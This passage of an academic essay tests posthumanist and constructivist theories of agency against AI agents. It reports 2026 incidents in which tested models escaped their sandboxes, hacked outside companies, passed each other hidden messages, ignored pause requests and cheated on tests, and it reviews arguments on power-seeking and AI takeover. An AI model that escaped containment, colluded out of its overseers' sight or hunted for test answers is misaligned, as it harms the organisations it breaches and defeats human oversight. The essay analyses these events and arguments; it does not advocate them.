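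The Replika and Character.ai cases concern harm to people, which a regulator could address without giving the chatbot moral standing. The argument also depends on consciousness being hidden. Goals are not hidden in the same way, because an observer can check whether an AI agent finds another route when the first is blocked, without settling whether the agent feels anything.

Pasandi and Pasandi take their idea that the self is made up of relationships partly from Braidotti. They report that she applied it directly to AI in 2025, calling for "affirmative ethics as a communal praxis". As they describe it, she was writing about the "posthuman convergence" of digital, environmental and social systems, which is only loosely related to what one software agent will do.

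Carrigan (2025), in *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation*, worries that posthumanists may be inadvertently helping to build a legal case for treating language models as persons. In response, he draws on the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati, who grounds humanism in relations between people. He prefers this to listing what only humans can do, because machines keep acquiring the abilities on such lists. A theorist can therefore use relations to exclude chatbots from the moral community or to include them, depending on which relations the theorist thinks count.

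### Machinic agency and the stochastic parrot

Another line of work starts from language and criticizes the computational linguist Emily Bender, who with several colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models* (Celis Bueno and Markelj, 2024) sets out her reasoning before attacking it. Bender distinguishes the form of language (marks, pixels or sounds) from its meaning, which connects the form to what a speaker intends to communicate about the world. She argues that a model trained only on form cannot learn this connection because it never encounters it, yet readers still imagine a mind behind the fluent text. She fears that people who treat machines as human will come to treat one another as less than human, so she wants to keep the boundary between humans and machines clear.

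Celis Bueno and Markelj's first reply is historical. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words seem intelligent but only repeat themselves when questioned, whereas speech comes from a person who knows. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel find the same contrast in Bender. Derrida had attacked this contrast decades earlier as "logocentrism". He argued that writing shapes the speaker from the start rather than merely copying speech. Stiegler extended the point from writing to all technology. If this is right, nobody has ever been the sole source of their own words, and people and machines now produce texts together.

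Two further replies question Bender's assumptions. Hayles objects that calling language models parrots assumes that only human cognition really counts. Tobias Rees argues that Bender's definition of meaning belongs to a particular period. In his view, language models give practical form to an older rival theory, Ferdinand de Saussure's structuralism, in which language is a system of combinations that works independently of what any speaker intends.

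Celis Bueno and Markelj then propose a different object of study. Kant asked what in the human subject makes knowledge and experience possible. The media theorist Erich Hörl thinks the technical environment has taken over this role in the digital age, so critics should examine how it makes people into the subjects they are. Celis Bueno and Markelj use "machinic agency", among other concepts, to do this. "Machinic" comes from Deleuze and Guattari, who called any productive arrangement a machine and counted people among its parts. A critic using this approach would ask how a chatbot affects the way its users write and what they want, and would care much less whether it understands them.

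That is a reasonable thing to study, but it doesn't refute Bender. Her argument may resemble Plato's and still be correct, and the fact that writing shapes people doesn't show that a text predictor knows what "rash" refers to. The better objection is that her argument was about systems that learn from text alone, and many newer ones also learn from images or from attempting tasks. When an AI agent runs a program that crashes, the error message is a result of what the agent did. This gives it some connection between words and what happens, however one defines meaning.

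The question of goals would remain largely open whichever side is right about meaning and understanding. A system can delete the wrong database without meaning anything by it, and one that understood every word might do nothing but answer questions.

### Flowers on a very large screen

Zylinska (2025), in *Bio-AI*, writes about generative art rather than chatbots or agents. She focuses especially on Refik Anadol's wall-sized installations, in which AI-generated flowers and corals bloom and dissolve. One installation draws on data about plants, fungi and animals from more than 16 rainforest sites. Zylinska observes that people sway and lie on the floor, moving with the pixels, and she argues that these works, which critics have dismissed as lava lamps or screensavers, make them feel alive. She calls this "data animism", after the practice of attributing sentience to plants, spirits or even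 machines.

Zylinska compares generative AI to early cinema. The philosopher Henri Bergson thought film movement was false because a projector only strings still pictures together. Deleuze answered that viewers receive the movement directly, and that film allows a way of seeing that does not belong to a human eye. Early films had little story and a lot of motion, and audiences responded physically, most famously to the Lumière brothers' train in 1896. Zylinska suggests that generative AI may have taken over early film's role now that people watch films privately and for the plot. On this account, the liveliness arises between the pixels, the data, the screen and the visitors, so she does not need to claim that the software itself is alive.

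Her clearest example of several things producing an effect together is *Mosaic Virus* (2018–2019), by the artist Anna Ridler. Ridler photographed and labelled 10,000 tulips and trained an image model on them over a year. In the resulting videos, the price of Bitcoin controls the stripes on the petals. The title refers to the disease that striped real tulips in the seventeenth century, when speculation raised the price of one bulb to nearly that of an Amsterdam townhouse. The artist, the model and the currency market all contribute to each petal, though only Ridler was trying to make a tulip.

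Zylinska ends by proposing an "ethical data animism". She takes from Emmanuel Levinas the idea that other beings make demands on us before we understand them, and extends it beyond humans. She follows Bergson in seeing life, and data too, as a flow that resists division into separate objects. She doesn't expect harmony between humans and nonhumans, and she insists that people remain responsible for what the servers consume. She also writes that because AI already affects survival through its use of resources and data, it does not threaten human autonomy in some science-fictional future. But present damage is not evidence against a later danger, and elsewhere in the article she includes the threat of human extinction among concerns she calls justifiable.

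The animist feeling is an unreliable guide to whether an AI system is pursuing a goal. Anadol's moving corals produce plenty of it, but his software does not look for another way to hold an audience that has started to leave. An agent that quietly edits files on a server produces no such feeling, yet it may be pursuing a goal. Zylinska describes a relation between viewers and images, and her account does not require the feeling to correspond to what the system is trying to do.

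### An "eldritch" bot on social media

Truth Terminal, a bot that Andy Ayrey created and gave an account on the social network X, comes closer to an AI agent. In 2024 it became known for promoting a joke cryptocurrency that somebody else had launched. In *Eldritch Technics*, Mitew (2025) calls it a "quasi-agent". He wants an alternative to the familiar views of AI as a tool and as an existential threat. "Eldritch" alludes to H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and Mitew uses it for an entity that works among people according to a logic they can only partly understand.

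Mitew builds his account from three theories. Actor-network theory explains the bot's apparent autonomy as an effect of its relations with its creator, training data, other models, users and hardware. Object-oriented ontology, the philosophy of Graham Harman, holds that every object has a reality beyond all its relations, and Mitew locates this hidden reality in the neural network's internal layers. The third theory, the "machinic phylum", comes from Deleuze and Guattari and later writers. It treats technology as one continuous process of self-organisation in which new capacities can appear suddenly, as ice forms when water cools.

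The first two theories conflict. For Latour, a thing is what it does in its trials with others, whereas for Harman it is always more than that. Mitew calls this a tension and says that the theories balance each other. The conflict is useful because Latour's trials show only past behaviour, while Harman's view allows for something in the bot that its record has not revealed. But Harman makes that something permanently inaccessible, whereas a disposition can be tested. Glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and a manufacturer can find out how fragile by dropping a few samples. Researchers can likewise put copies of a model into new situations and see what they do.

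Mitew attributes "strategic adaptation" and "resistance to containment protocols" to Truth Terminal. These claims would be important if he supported them, but he describes no episode in which the bot resisted anything, so a reader can't tell whether the bot worked around a restriction, Ayrey loosened it, or it failed. Actor-network theory's method of following each participant in turn ought to help answer this.

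Mitew also argues that because such systems are opaque and keep changing, governments and researchers should stop aiming for full legibility and replace containment with adaptive strategies. Giving up on full legibility is sensible if it means only that nobody will understand every detail of a large model. But it doesn't follow that containment should be replaced. Laboratories contain viruses partly because they can't predict what the viruses would do outside. Mitew describes the bot's unexpected actions as expressions of its self-organising potential rather than malfunctions, but this doesn't help an engineer who finds an unexpected transfer of money and needs to know whether a bug, a user's trick or the system's own plan was behind it.

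*Eldritch Agency* (Mitew, 2026) makes the same argument under a new title. *Large Language Models as Revolutionary Media Objects* (Lungu, 2025) also combines actor-network theory with object-oriented ontology, but applies them to language models as part of the infrastructure of digital capitalism. Puzio lists AI agents among her keywords but writes about language models. Of the works discussed so far, only Mitew's has as its main case a particular system that acts in public.

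A more ordinary example shows the difference between answering and acting. *The declining potential for agency with LLMs* (Carrigan 2026) quotes the management scholar Ethan Mollick on a map that a recent model had made for him. The model made all of the hundreds of small decisions the map required, and Mollick neither understood them nor had a chance to weigh in. Carrigan concludes that each generation of models leaves less room for the user's agency. Bennett could reply that the map still came from a grouping that included Mollick, the model and its training data, but that would also be true of a map he had drawn with a model's help a few years earlier. A theory of shared agency needs some way to register the change in who makes the choices. In this case, one could count how many Mollick and the model each made.

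Social theorists have had little part in designing these systems. Agirdag called this a missed opportunity in *How social theory missed a Copernican moment with large language models* (2026), giving actor-network theory's long discussion of nonhuman agency as one example. Agirdag argues that such ideas could have helped people anticipate and interpret what engineers were building, but does not claim that Latour's books contained a blueprint for a language model.

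### Dissent among the posthumanists

In *Humanism strikes back?*, Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025) write that posthumanist scholars have so far tended to embrace AI because it can unsettle humanist ideas. If a machine can write an essay, writing essays no longer sets humans apart. Cadman, Tanner and Pang also want a posthumanist ethics of AI, but they think this enthusiasm confuses two kinds of self-development.

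One kind of self-development is "post-dualist". A post-dualist refuses to divide the world into active minds and passive matter, so the phrase most naturally refers to development in which a self takes shape together with its body, tools and surroundings, as when a violinist's hearing and posture change over years with an instrument. The other kind, "technical self-development", is technical development that humans do not supervise. A simple example is a program that tests changes to its own code overnight and keeps those that raise its score. Cadman, Tanner and Pang call technical self-development "ontologically discrete" from other forms of material agency, meaning that it is different in kind from the liveliness that posthumanists find in all matter.

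A program that rewrites itself overnight keeps changes because they raise a score, and its makers may have chosen a bad score. Theories that put all agency on one level have trouble explaining why this calls for a closer look at the program than at a garden that grows overnight. If all matter is active in the same sense, the program has no special status, since it and the garden are both nonhuman, change without instructions, and surprise people.

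Cadman, Tanner and Pang also fear that posthumanists could make the political mistake of promoting technologies that revive the humanism they oppose. This could happen if they overlook the humanist and human-centred aspects of AI innovation and how quickly people see chatbots as human. Braidotti (2019) helps to explain how, because she describes the posthuman predicament as the meeting of two criticisms, one of the ideal of "Man" as the measure of all things and one of the ranking of humans above other species. An AI agent seems to help with the second because it is not human. But a company that sells an independent, rational problem-solver is selling something very like the old ideal of Man, so the ideal survives in a machine even as the human species loses its special position.

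There is some enthusiasm of the kind they have in mind. In June 2026 the Institute of Network Cultures (2026) published a text whose author asks whether the posthuman future imagined by the cyberfeminist writer Sadie Plant, with its self-governing machines, might already be here but unevenly distributed. The author also grants that the internet is a constant source of exploitation. Other posthumanists never had such hopes. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) says that his school does not focus on constructing a future in which something supersedes us, so he can accept the political warning without changing his position.

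An enthusiast could better answer the claim about kinds by denying that any technical development is really unsupervised. Someone wrote the program that runs overnight, chose the score and pays for the electricity. Even the dozens of agents that wrote the computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked under one researcher. The hidden network of workers and firms that Puzio describes supports this reply. The reply makes supervision a matter of degree, but a large difference in degree can still matter, because one researcher cannot read everything that dozens of agents write in 11 days.

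The enthusiast could also point out that "unsupervised by humans" is itself a human-centred definition, since it sorts nonhuman processes by whether people are watching. It also sorts them badly, because crystals grow without supervision, while an AI agent may work around an obstacle as its user looks on. A definition based on goals, meaning whether the system selects its steps for where they lead, would separate these cases more usefully. It would also preserve what seems right in Cadman, Tanner and Pang's argument, that active things can differ from one another in ways that call for separate treatment.

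Finally, a theorist might reply that putting everything on one level was never meant to make everything equal. Bennett allows that some members of an assemblage have more power than others, and Puzio speaks of a plurality of agencies. But neither explains how one kind of agency differs from another, and until someone does, a theorist who gives this reply concedes that a distinction is needed without supplying one.

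## Do these theories handle AI agents better than constructivism does?

New materialists present their view as an improvement on constructivism, and Bennett states the complaint most directly. One morning in Baltimore, she stopped to look at a work glove, a mat of pollen, a dead rat, a bottle cap and a stick that had collected at a storm drain. She uses "thing-power" to mean the ability of such objects to produce effects of their own, in this case on her. A constructivist would reply that she stopped because of what "rat" and "plastic" mean in her culture, combined with her own life history. Bennett admits that this could be so, but suggests that the thoughts in her head were lively matter too.

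She objects that when a thing seems to have some power, educated modern people reflexively trace that power to culture or to what some humans are doing to others, so they never find out what the thing contributed. But she also defends this reflex, because when somebody justifies an oppressive arrangement by calling it natural, a constructivist can show the politics behind it, "and that is a good thing". She considers such unmasking indispensable for holding officials to account. She wants critics to use it sparingly, though, because exposing greed or hypocrisy doesn't reliably make anyone angry, and because unmasking only ever reveals something human. She advises critics to pay attention to the thing first and postpone suspicion.

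Postponing suspicion costs little in front of a storm drain. It may cost more when a company's product has done damage and the company describes the product as acting by itself. Five questions help to decide which approach suits AI agents better:

- Can the theory say that a system acted when nobody treated it as acting?
- Can it explain behaviour that no group intended?
- Can it tell an AI agent from a hammer?
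- Can it explain why people count one system as a tool here and as an agent there?
- What evidence would change its verdict?

### Agency as a status that people confer

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, apply constructivism directly to AI agents. They argue that people decide who counts as an agent through their dealings with one another, and that the answer can vary with the observer or the law. On this view, agency is not a property that a model can have more or less of, so computer scientists are mistaken to call models "increasingly agentic."

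Part of the evidence comes from anthropologists who study language. In some languages, including Samoan, a speaker can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw a rock" than in "the boy fell." Anthropologists can therefore record whom speakers present as an agent, and on what occasions. English speakers can easily leave the agent out of a sentence. Laura Ahearn reviewed such work in 2001 and concluded that researchers should study how agency is "socioculturally mediated" in particular times and places, and that it is not useful to talk of people having more or less agency.

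The sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues ask under what conditions people start to treat an AI system as an agent, a process they call social licensing. In an experiment by Anicker and Gunnar Flaßhoff, some people described ChatGPT as something like an agent after using it, and others did not. In a 1994 article on fetuses, another sociologist, Monica Casper, warned that researchers who attribute agency to nonhumans, as actor-network theorists do, may draw attention away from the humans who hold power.

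Timaite and Castelle take their definition of agency from N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who also use the phrase "distributed agency". The definition has two parts, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers how others respond, by praising or blaming and by recognising rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle checked six definitions of software agents from the 1990s against this one. All six included control and composition, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any part of accountability.

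They find the same gap in today's AI agents. They ask whether a user would blame an agent for failing when the model will not learn from the blame, and whether anyone would give it a gift and expect one back. They also compare researchers who test models for deception to the witch-doctors of the Azande, who use divination to find the hidden agent behind a misfortune. A researcher who tells a model to want something, and so invites it to deceive, has treated it as an agent before the experiment starts. On their definition, such models are agents, "but only for these researchers".

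The evidence shows that people attribute agency differently, but it doesn't show that their attributions can't be right or wrong. Samoan grammar reveals how a speaker sees the boy, but he threw the rock however the speaker describes it. The definition is a bigger problem. Accountability depends on how others respond, but control and composition are capacities that a system could have even if everyone ignored it. So half of the definition consists of the kind of property that Timaite and Castelle set out to reject.

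### The 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the solutions to the test. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account in August. It reports that, as early as May, agents that should have been working separately had found a way to leave one another messages. They divided up the work and shared discoveries. One agent objected in its written reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside the test, but it carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a deadline. Other agents refused to join in.

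OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which reached the real systems of three organisations. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm with which it ran the environment.

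The OpenAI case fits Bennett's concept of an assemblage very well. It contained agents, flawed software, a scoring system, absent safeguards and some very hard problems. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. No member ran the group. The agents sometimes got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, yet together they achieved more than any one of them could alone. A new materialist can explain this growth in power very well, but not why so much varied activity went towards test answers. In this account, as with the blackout, switching off a safeguard also becomes just one contribution among many.

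A constructivist would start with the people involved. In Anthropic's case, both firms believed the environment was sealed, so neither checked it properly. Pinch and Bijker would call this closure, because everyone involved saw the problem as solved. In OpenAI's case, a constructivist would ask who chose the impossible tasks and who decided to run them without the usual protections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, also blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident.

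This account identifies decisions that someone could make differently next time, which Bennett's does not. But the environment was open even though everyone involved believed it was closed, and the models went outside it. The constructivist account also does little to explain why Anthropic's three models behaved so differently once there were signs that their targets were real. The oldest model wrote in its reasoning that they were real and continued the attack. The second considered the possibility and wrongly dismissed it. The newest stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, and the circumstances did differ. But all three models came from the same company and had similar instructions, so it is reasonable to look for part of the explanation in the models.

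### Action that nobody noticed

Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company did not find it until late July. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. OpenAI staff missed the agents' collusion for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

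A new materialist can simply say that the models acted during those months because they altered other systems, whether or not anyone was watching. A constructivist who makes agency depend on attribution seems to have to say either that the models became agents in July, when people read the records, or that reading the records in July somehow made them agents back in April.

A constructivist could reply in two ways. The first is that the testers had already given the models a role, and so treated them as actors, by telling them to break into something. That is true, but nobody had assigned them the real companies as targets. The second reply is better. Entering someone's land can be trespass before the owner finds out, because the rule against it already exists, and a society could likewise have a rule about what counts as acting. But the rule would have to specify what a system must do to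 qualify, so the system's conduct would settle the matter, which gives the new materialist the stronger position on this question.

### Results that nobody intended

Constructivists can explain unintended results when the cause is a practice whose effects people failed to foresee. OpenAI found that attempts at elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and that training then reinforced them. Nobody at the company wanted a model that cheats, but its engineers built the procedure that rewarded cheating. A sociologist could study why they trusted it, and why the people handling a security problem in early July did not understand the importance of what colleagues had seen in late May.

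The message-sharing is harder for constructivists to explain. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate, and that it often began when one agent found a note another had left for its own use. The notes then changed what the next agents did. No group's interpretation guided this process, and the people who might have interpreted it didn't know it was happening. Bennett's idea that effects arise from things in combination describes it well, so she has the advantage here too, though a smaller one.

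Neither approach explains why many of the agents kept breaking into Hugging Face for days when they already had the right answer. They had read online that the test also checked how a solver reached the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra effort didn't improve their results. Bennett's "trajectory", a direction without an end, can't account for effort that continued because of a mistake about what would count as success. The company's wishes can't account for it either, since the company didn't want the agents to do any of this. The obvious explanation is that the agents were selecting actions to pass the test and were wrong about what passing required.

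### The hammer

Latour wanted objects to count as actors. He complained that if only people with intentions can act, "it is hard to see how a hammer, a basket, a door closer" could. Bennett discusses a knife that has killed someone, and agrees with the critic John Frow that the differences between persons and things need "to be flattened", by which he means set side by side instead of ranked. She doesn't deny that the differences exist, but her terms for agency apply to hammers as well as to AI agents.

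This failure has the same cause as her success with unnoticed action. Her definition requires only an effect, whether or not anyone notices it, which is why she could say that the models acted in April. But if a hammer slides off a scaffold at night and cracks a windscreen in an empty street, then by this definition the hammer has acted in the same sense. Any condition strict enough to exclude the hammer has to concern how the effect came about.

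Such a condition need not reintroduce an audience. A system can try one route, fail and try another with nobody watching, so a theorist who required this could include the April incidents and still exclude the hammer. Hayles does something similar when she reserves "cognizer" for things that interpret information. But the theorist would have to give up the equal treatment of all matter, which Bennett values because she thinks it makes people more careful with the things around them.

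Timaite and Castelle could use flexibility to distinguish AI agents from hammers, but they don't. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model needed something it didn't have, tried several ways to get it, failed, and went back to find a route that didn't require it. The model was composing its behaviour to accomplish something, which no hammer does. Accountability doesn't distinguish the two, because by Timaite and Castelle's own account nobody consistently holds AI agents answerable, and nobody holds hammers answerable either.

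They think current models also lack flexibility, relying on Kockelman, whose argument resembles Bender's and has the same limit. As they note, he was discussing models without outside software, unlike those in the 2026 incidents. So neither theory passes the test as its authors apply it. The constructivists come closer because half of their definition doesn't involve attribution.

### Tool here, agent there

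Constructivism does best at explaining the labels people give to AI behavior. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) ends its headline with the words "on their own". Anthropic had called the same events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" ("harness" is another word for a scaffold). OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed", and *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) made the model sound even more independent. New materialism is a theory about what matter does, so it can't explain why the wording varies so much. Constructivism might, because constructivists study who benefits from the wording.

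Timaite and Castelle predicted in 2025 that companies would gain by moving blame onto their models, and critics of OpenAI soon said that this was happening. A commentator in Fortune (2026) called the phrase "going rogue" convenient for the companies. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that such language can thwart investigations by obscuring how the systems work. A writer for Lawfare noted that a company's apology for an escape also "doubles as an advertisement", because a model clever enough to escape is an impressive product to sell.

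The prediction fits Anthropic less well. The company said it had seen no model "pursuing a goal of its own", and that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This account could also serve Anthropic's interests, since a firm that sells a well-behaved model would rather admit to a configuration error than to a disobedient product. But if blaming the model and excusing it can both serve a company's interests, we can't use those interests to judge which description is true. The incidents themselves also differed, since OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to contain them, while Anthropic's used a connection that somebody had left open.

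Shifting the blame hasn't worked especially well either. By November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the OpenAI incident, and their inquiries focused on a company. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite an experiment suggesting that when a robot does harm, people look for a human to hold responsible.

An example in Bennett's own book supports the constructivists. From about 1200 until 1846, English law recognized the deodand, an object forfeit to the Crown for having some part in a person's death, such as a carriage that ran over a pedestrian. Carriages lost this status because the law changed, even though they were still as dangerous as before.

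New materialists can still contribute something, because surroundings change what a system does as well as what people call it. OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and controlling software that ChatGPT's customers get, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Someone who calls the model a tool in one setting and an agent in the other may be responding to a real difference in behaviour. But constructivism clearly better explains why people's labels differ, because they differed over single events in which the surroundings were the same for everyone.

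The labels also hide a disagreement about what "rogue" means. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, grants that OpenAI's models kept the objective their engineers had set, but still finds it deeply misleading to say that they didn't go rogue. A constructivist is well placed to notice that people can agree on every detail of the incident and still disagree about the word. But noticing this doesn't establish how dangerous a system is when it breaks into other companies' computers to achieve its assigned objective.

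### What would change each theorist's mind

Timaite and Castelle expect AI agency to become a coherent idea once people consistently hold AI agents accountable or the law requires them to. California has already granted driverless cars a limited licence of this kind and then withdrawn it. A researcher could check whether users blame their AI agents, demand explanations from them or feel obliged to them, and the results might contradict the theory's current conclusion.

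However, all of that evidence concerns people. If an AI agent worked undetected for a year and disabled a hospital, nothing it did would count towards its agency until somebody responded. And if companies persuaded the public and the courts to treat models as accountable, the models would become agents with no change in the software. This result is awkward for two authors who warn against such persuasion. They can reply that this is why regulators, not companies, should control the licence. But a regulator needs grounds for granting it, and would surely want to know what the system can do.

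Bennett offers less, because it is hard to imagine a discovery that would lead her to say an AI agent lacks agency when she already grants some to a bottle cap. She promotes the idea of lively matter because of what she describes as a hunch that picturing matter as dead encourages waste and conquest. Psychologists could test this by seeing whether people who adopt her view throw less away, but we would learn nothing about AI from the result.

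Bennett's claim about assemblages is more promising, because it implies that a group has effects its members don't have on their own. Engineers could run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a shared place to leave messages, and compare how well they do. If the groups did no better than the separate agents, that would count against assemblage agency in this case. Bennett proposes no such test, so the constructivists do better on this question because they commit to a condition, although it concerns the wrong thing.

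## What kind of agent do AI risk arguments describe, and do present systems fit?

Bennett would count an AI agent as an agent because it has effects, while Timaite and Castelle would do so only once people held it accountable. The best-known arguments about danger from AI instead require that the system choose its actions for their expected results. They also require a goal that lasts for a while, and some versions require a single system to keep the same goal in situations its makers never tested. They don't require the system to be conscious or anyone to regard it as an agent.

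### From almost any goal to power

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, even though nobody had built it to value its own survival, because it can't win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known statement of the idea, he claimed that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) defines an instrumental goal as one that nobody programmed into a system but that helps it reach the goals people did program. Bostrom lists five: preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring more resources.

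The argument has three steps, each followed by a note on whether that step requires a single system, a lasting goal, or a goal that stays the same in new settings.

1. A system has a goal and chooses actions that it expects to further that goal. (One system, and a goal that lasts as long as the plan.)
2. Staying in operation, keeping the goal and gaining resources would help with most goals. (None of the three. This is a claim about what would be useful, whoever did it.)
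3. A system capable enough to recognise this will tend to do these things. (One system and a lasting goal, since money gathered today helps only if something is still pursuing the goal tomorrow.)

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a longer argument on this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They are also strategically aware, meaning that this model includes what they could do with more power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

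4. Building such systems will become possible and affordable (65 per cent). (One system, and a goal that lasts as long as the plan.)
5. People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent). (None.)
6. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they meet, than to build ones that sometimes do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent). (One system and its behaviour in new settings, though not the same goal in all of them.)
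7. Some of these systems will meet inputs that lead them to seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage (65 per cent). (A goal that lasts long enough to do the damage.)
8. In total, this power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40 per cent). (Lasting goals, but not one system, because Carlsmith adds up the effects of many.)
9. That would be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent). (None.)

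Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

None of the nine premises explicitly requires a system to keep the same goal everywhere. A system would satisfy the sixth premise if it were harmless in 999 situations and then, in the thousandth, seized power for a goal it had never shown before. But to disempower humanity by carrying out a long plan, a single system would need to keep the same goal across many unfamiliar situations. The frightening version of the argument, in which one machine pursues one goal over a long period, therefore assumes more than Carlsmith's version does.

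### Thorstad and Gallow

A simple example illustrates the second step, about usefulness. Suppose a system can turn left, which leads to shutdown, or right, which leaves three other outcomes open. If its goal were picked at random from the four outcomes, turning right would be the better choice three times out of four. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

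The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that these theorems don't establish what people use them to support. He distinguishes three claims that often go by the same name. From weakest to strongest, they are that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An agent can find power useful without going to such lengths to get it, just as most people find money useful but don't rob banks. The junction example supports the first claim but doesn't show how far the system would go in pursuing power.

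A defender can answer that the theorems were meant only to show a tendency, and that Carlsmith argues separately for the remaining steps. That is fair to Carlsmith, whose seventh and eighth premises are about degree, but the argument then depends heavily on those premises. A defender can also reply that people who want money hold back partly because they have other values and because they would get caught, and a machine might have neither reason. This reply is good for a system far more capable than anyone who might stop it, but weaker for one that a company can still switch off.

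The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges the second step itself in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). He supposes that an agent's desires are random and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. He finds three biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more options later. Preserving present desires was on Bostrom's list, but Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items. He concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

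One could reply that the third bias supports most of Bostrom's list after all, because a system that is off has no later choices and money gives it more options. But a bid for power is a gamble, and Gallow's first bias counts against gambles, so the two biases can conflict. One can also object that nobody will pick an AI's goals at random. Companies train systems to finish long and difficult tasks, and resources and uninterrupted running time help with those. They also train systems to accept shutdown. Calculations that assume random goals can't show which influence is stronger, so we have to look at particular systems.

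### Would it act differently if the world did?

Researchers studying particular systems need a way to tell pursuing a result from merely producing it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

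Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on three squares of ice. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. An experimenter can change the chance of slipping, or move the cheese, and let the mouse learn of the change. If the mouse usually slipped and wanted the cheese, it would set off to the left to land on the right. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for working out, from the results of such experiments, which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

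A thermostat alone does not meet this definition. If an engineer swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat carries on as before and makes the room colder and colder. The thermostat together with the process that created it does meet the definition, because the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the swap. The same would be true of Latour's speed bump. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, because the training process adapts to changes in the world but the policy it produces is frozen. Language models are harder to classify because their weights are frozen too, yet a running model can read an error message and try something else.

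Where Kenton's definition mostly gives a yes or a no, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number. They start from Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. The researcher picks out a decision and an outcome that the system might be after. For every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, she writes down the prediction that assumes this much success at reaching the outcome and is otherwise as random as possible. She then takes whichever prediction fits the system's behaviour best and checks how far it beats a prediction that treats all the actions as equally likely. For one decision, the score is the average, over what the system actually does, of

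log (probability the best goal-based prediction gave that action) − log (1 / number of actions).

Suppose a mouse has two possible actions and, 90 per cent of the time, takes the one that leads to the cheese. The best goal-based prediction also gives that action a probability of 90 per cent. Its average log score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, while giving each action a probability of 50 per cent scores ln 0.5 = −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). By the same formula, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the figure MacDermott and colleagues give for their own example. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

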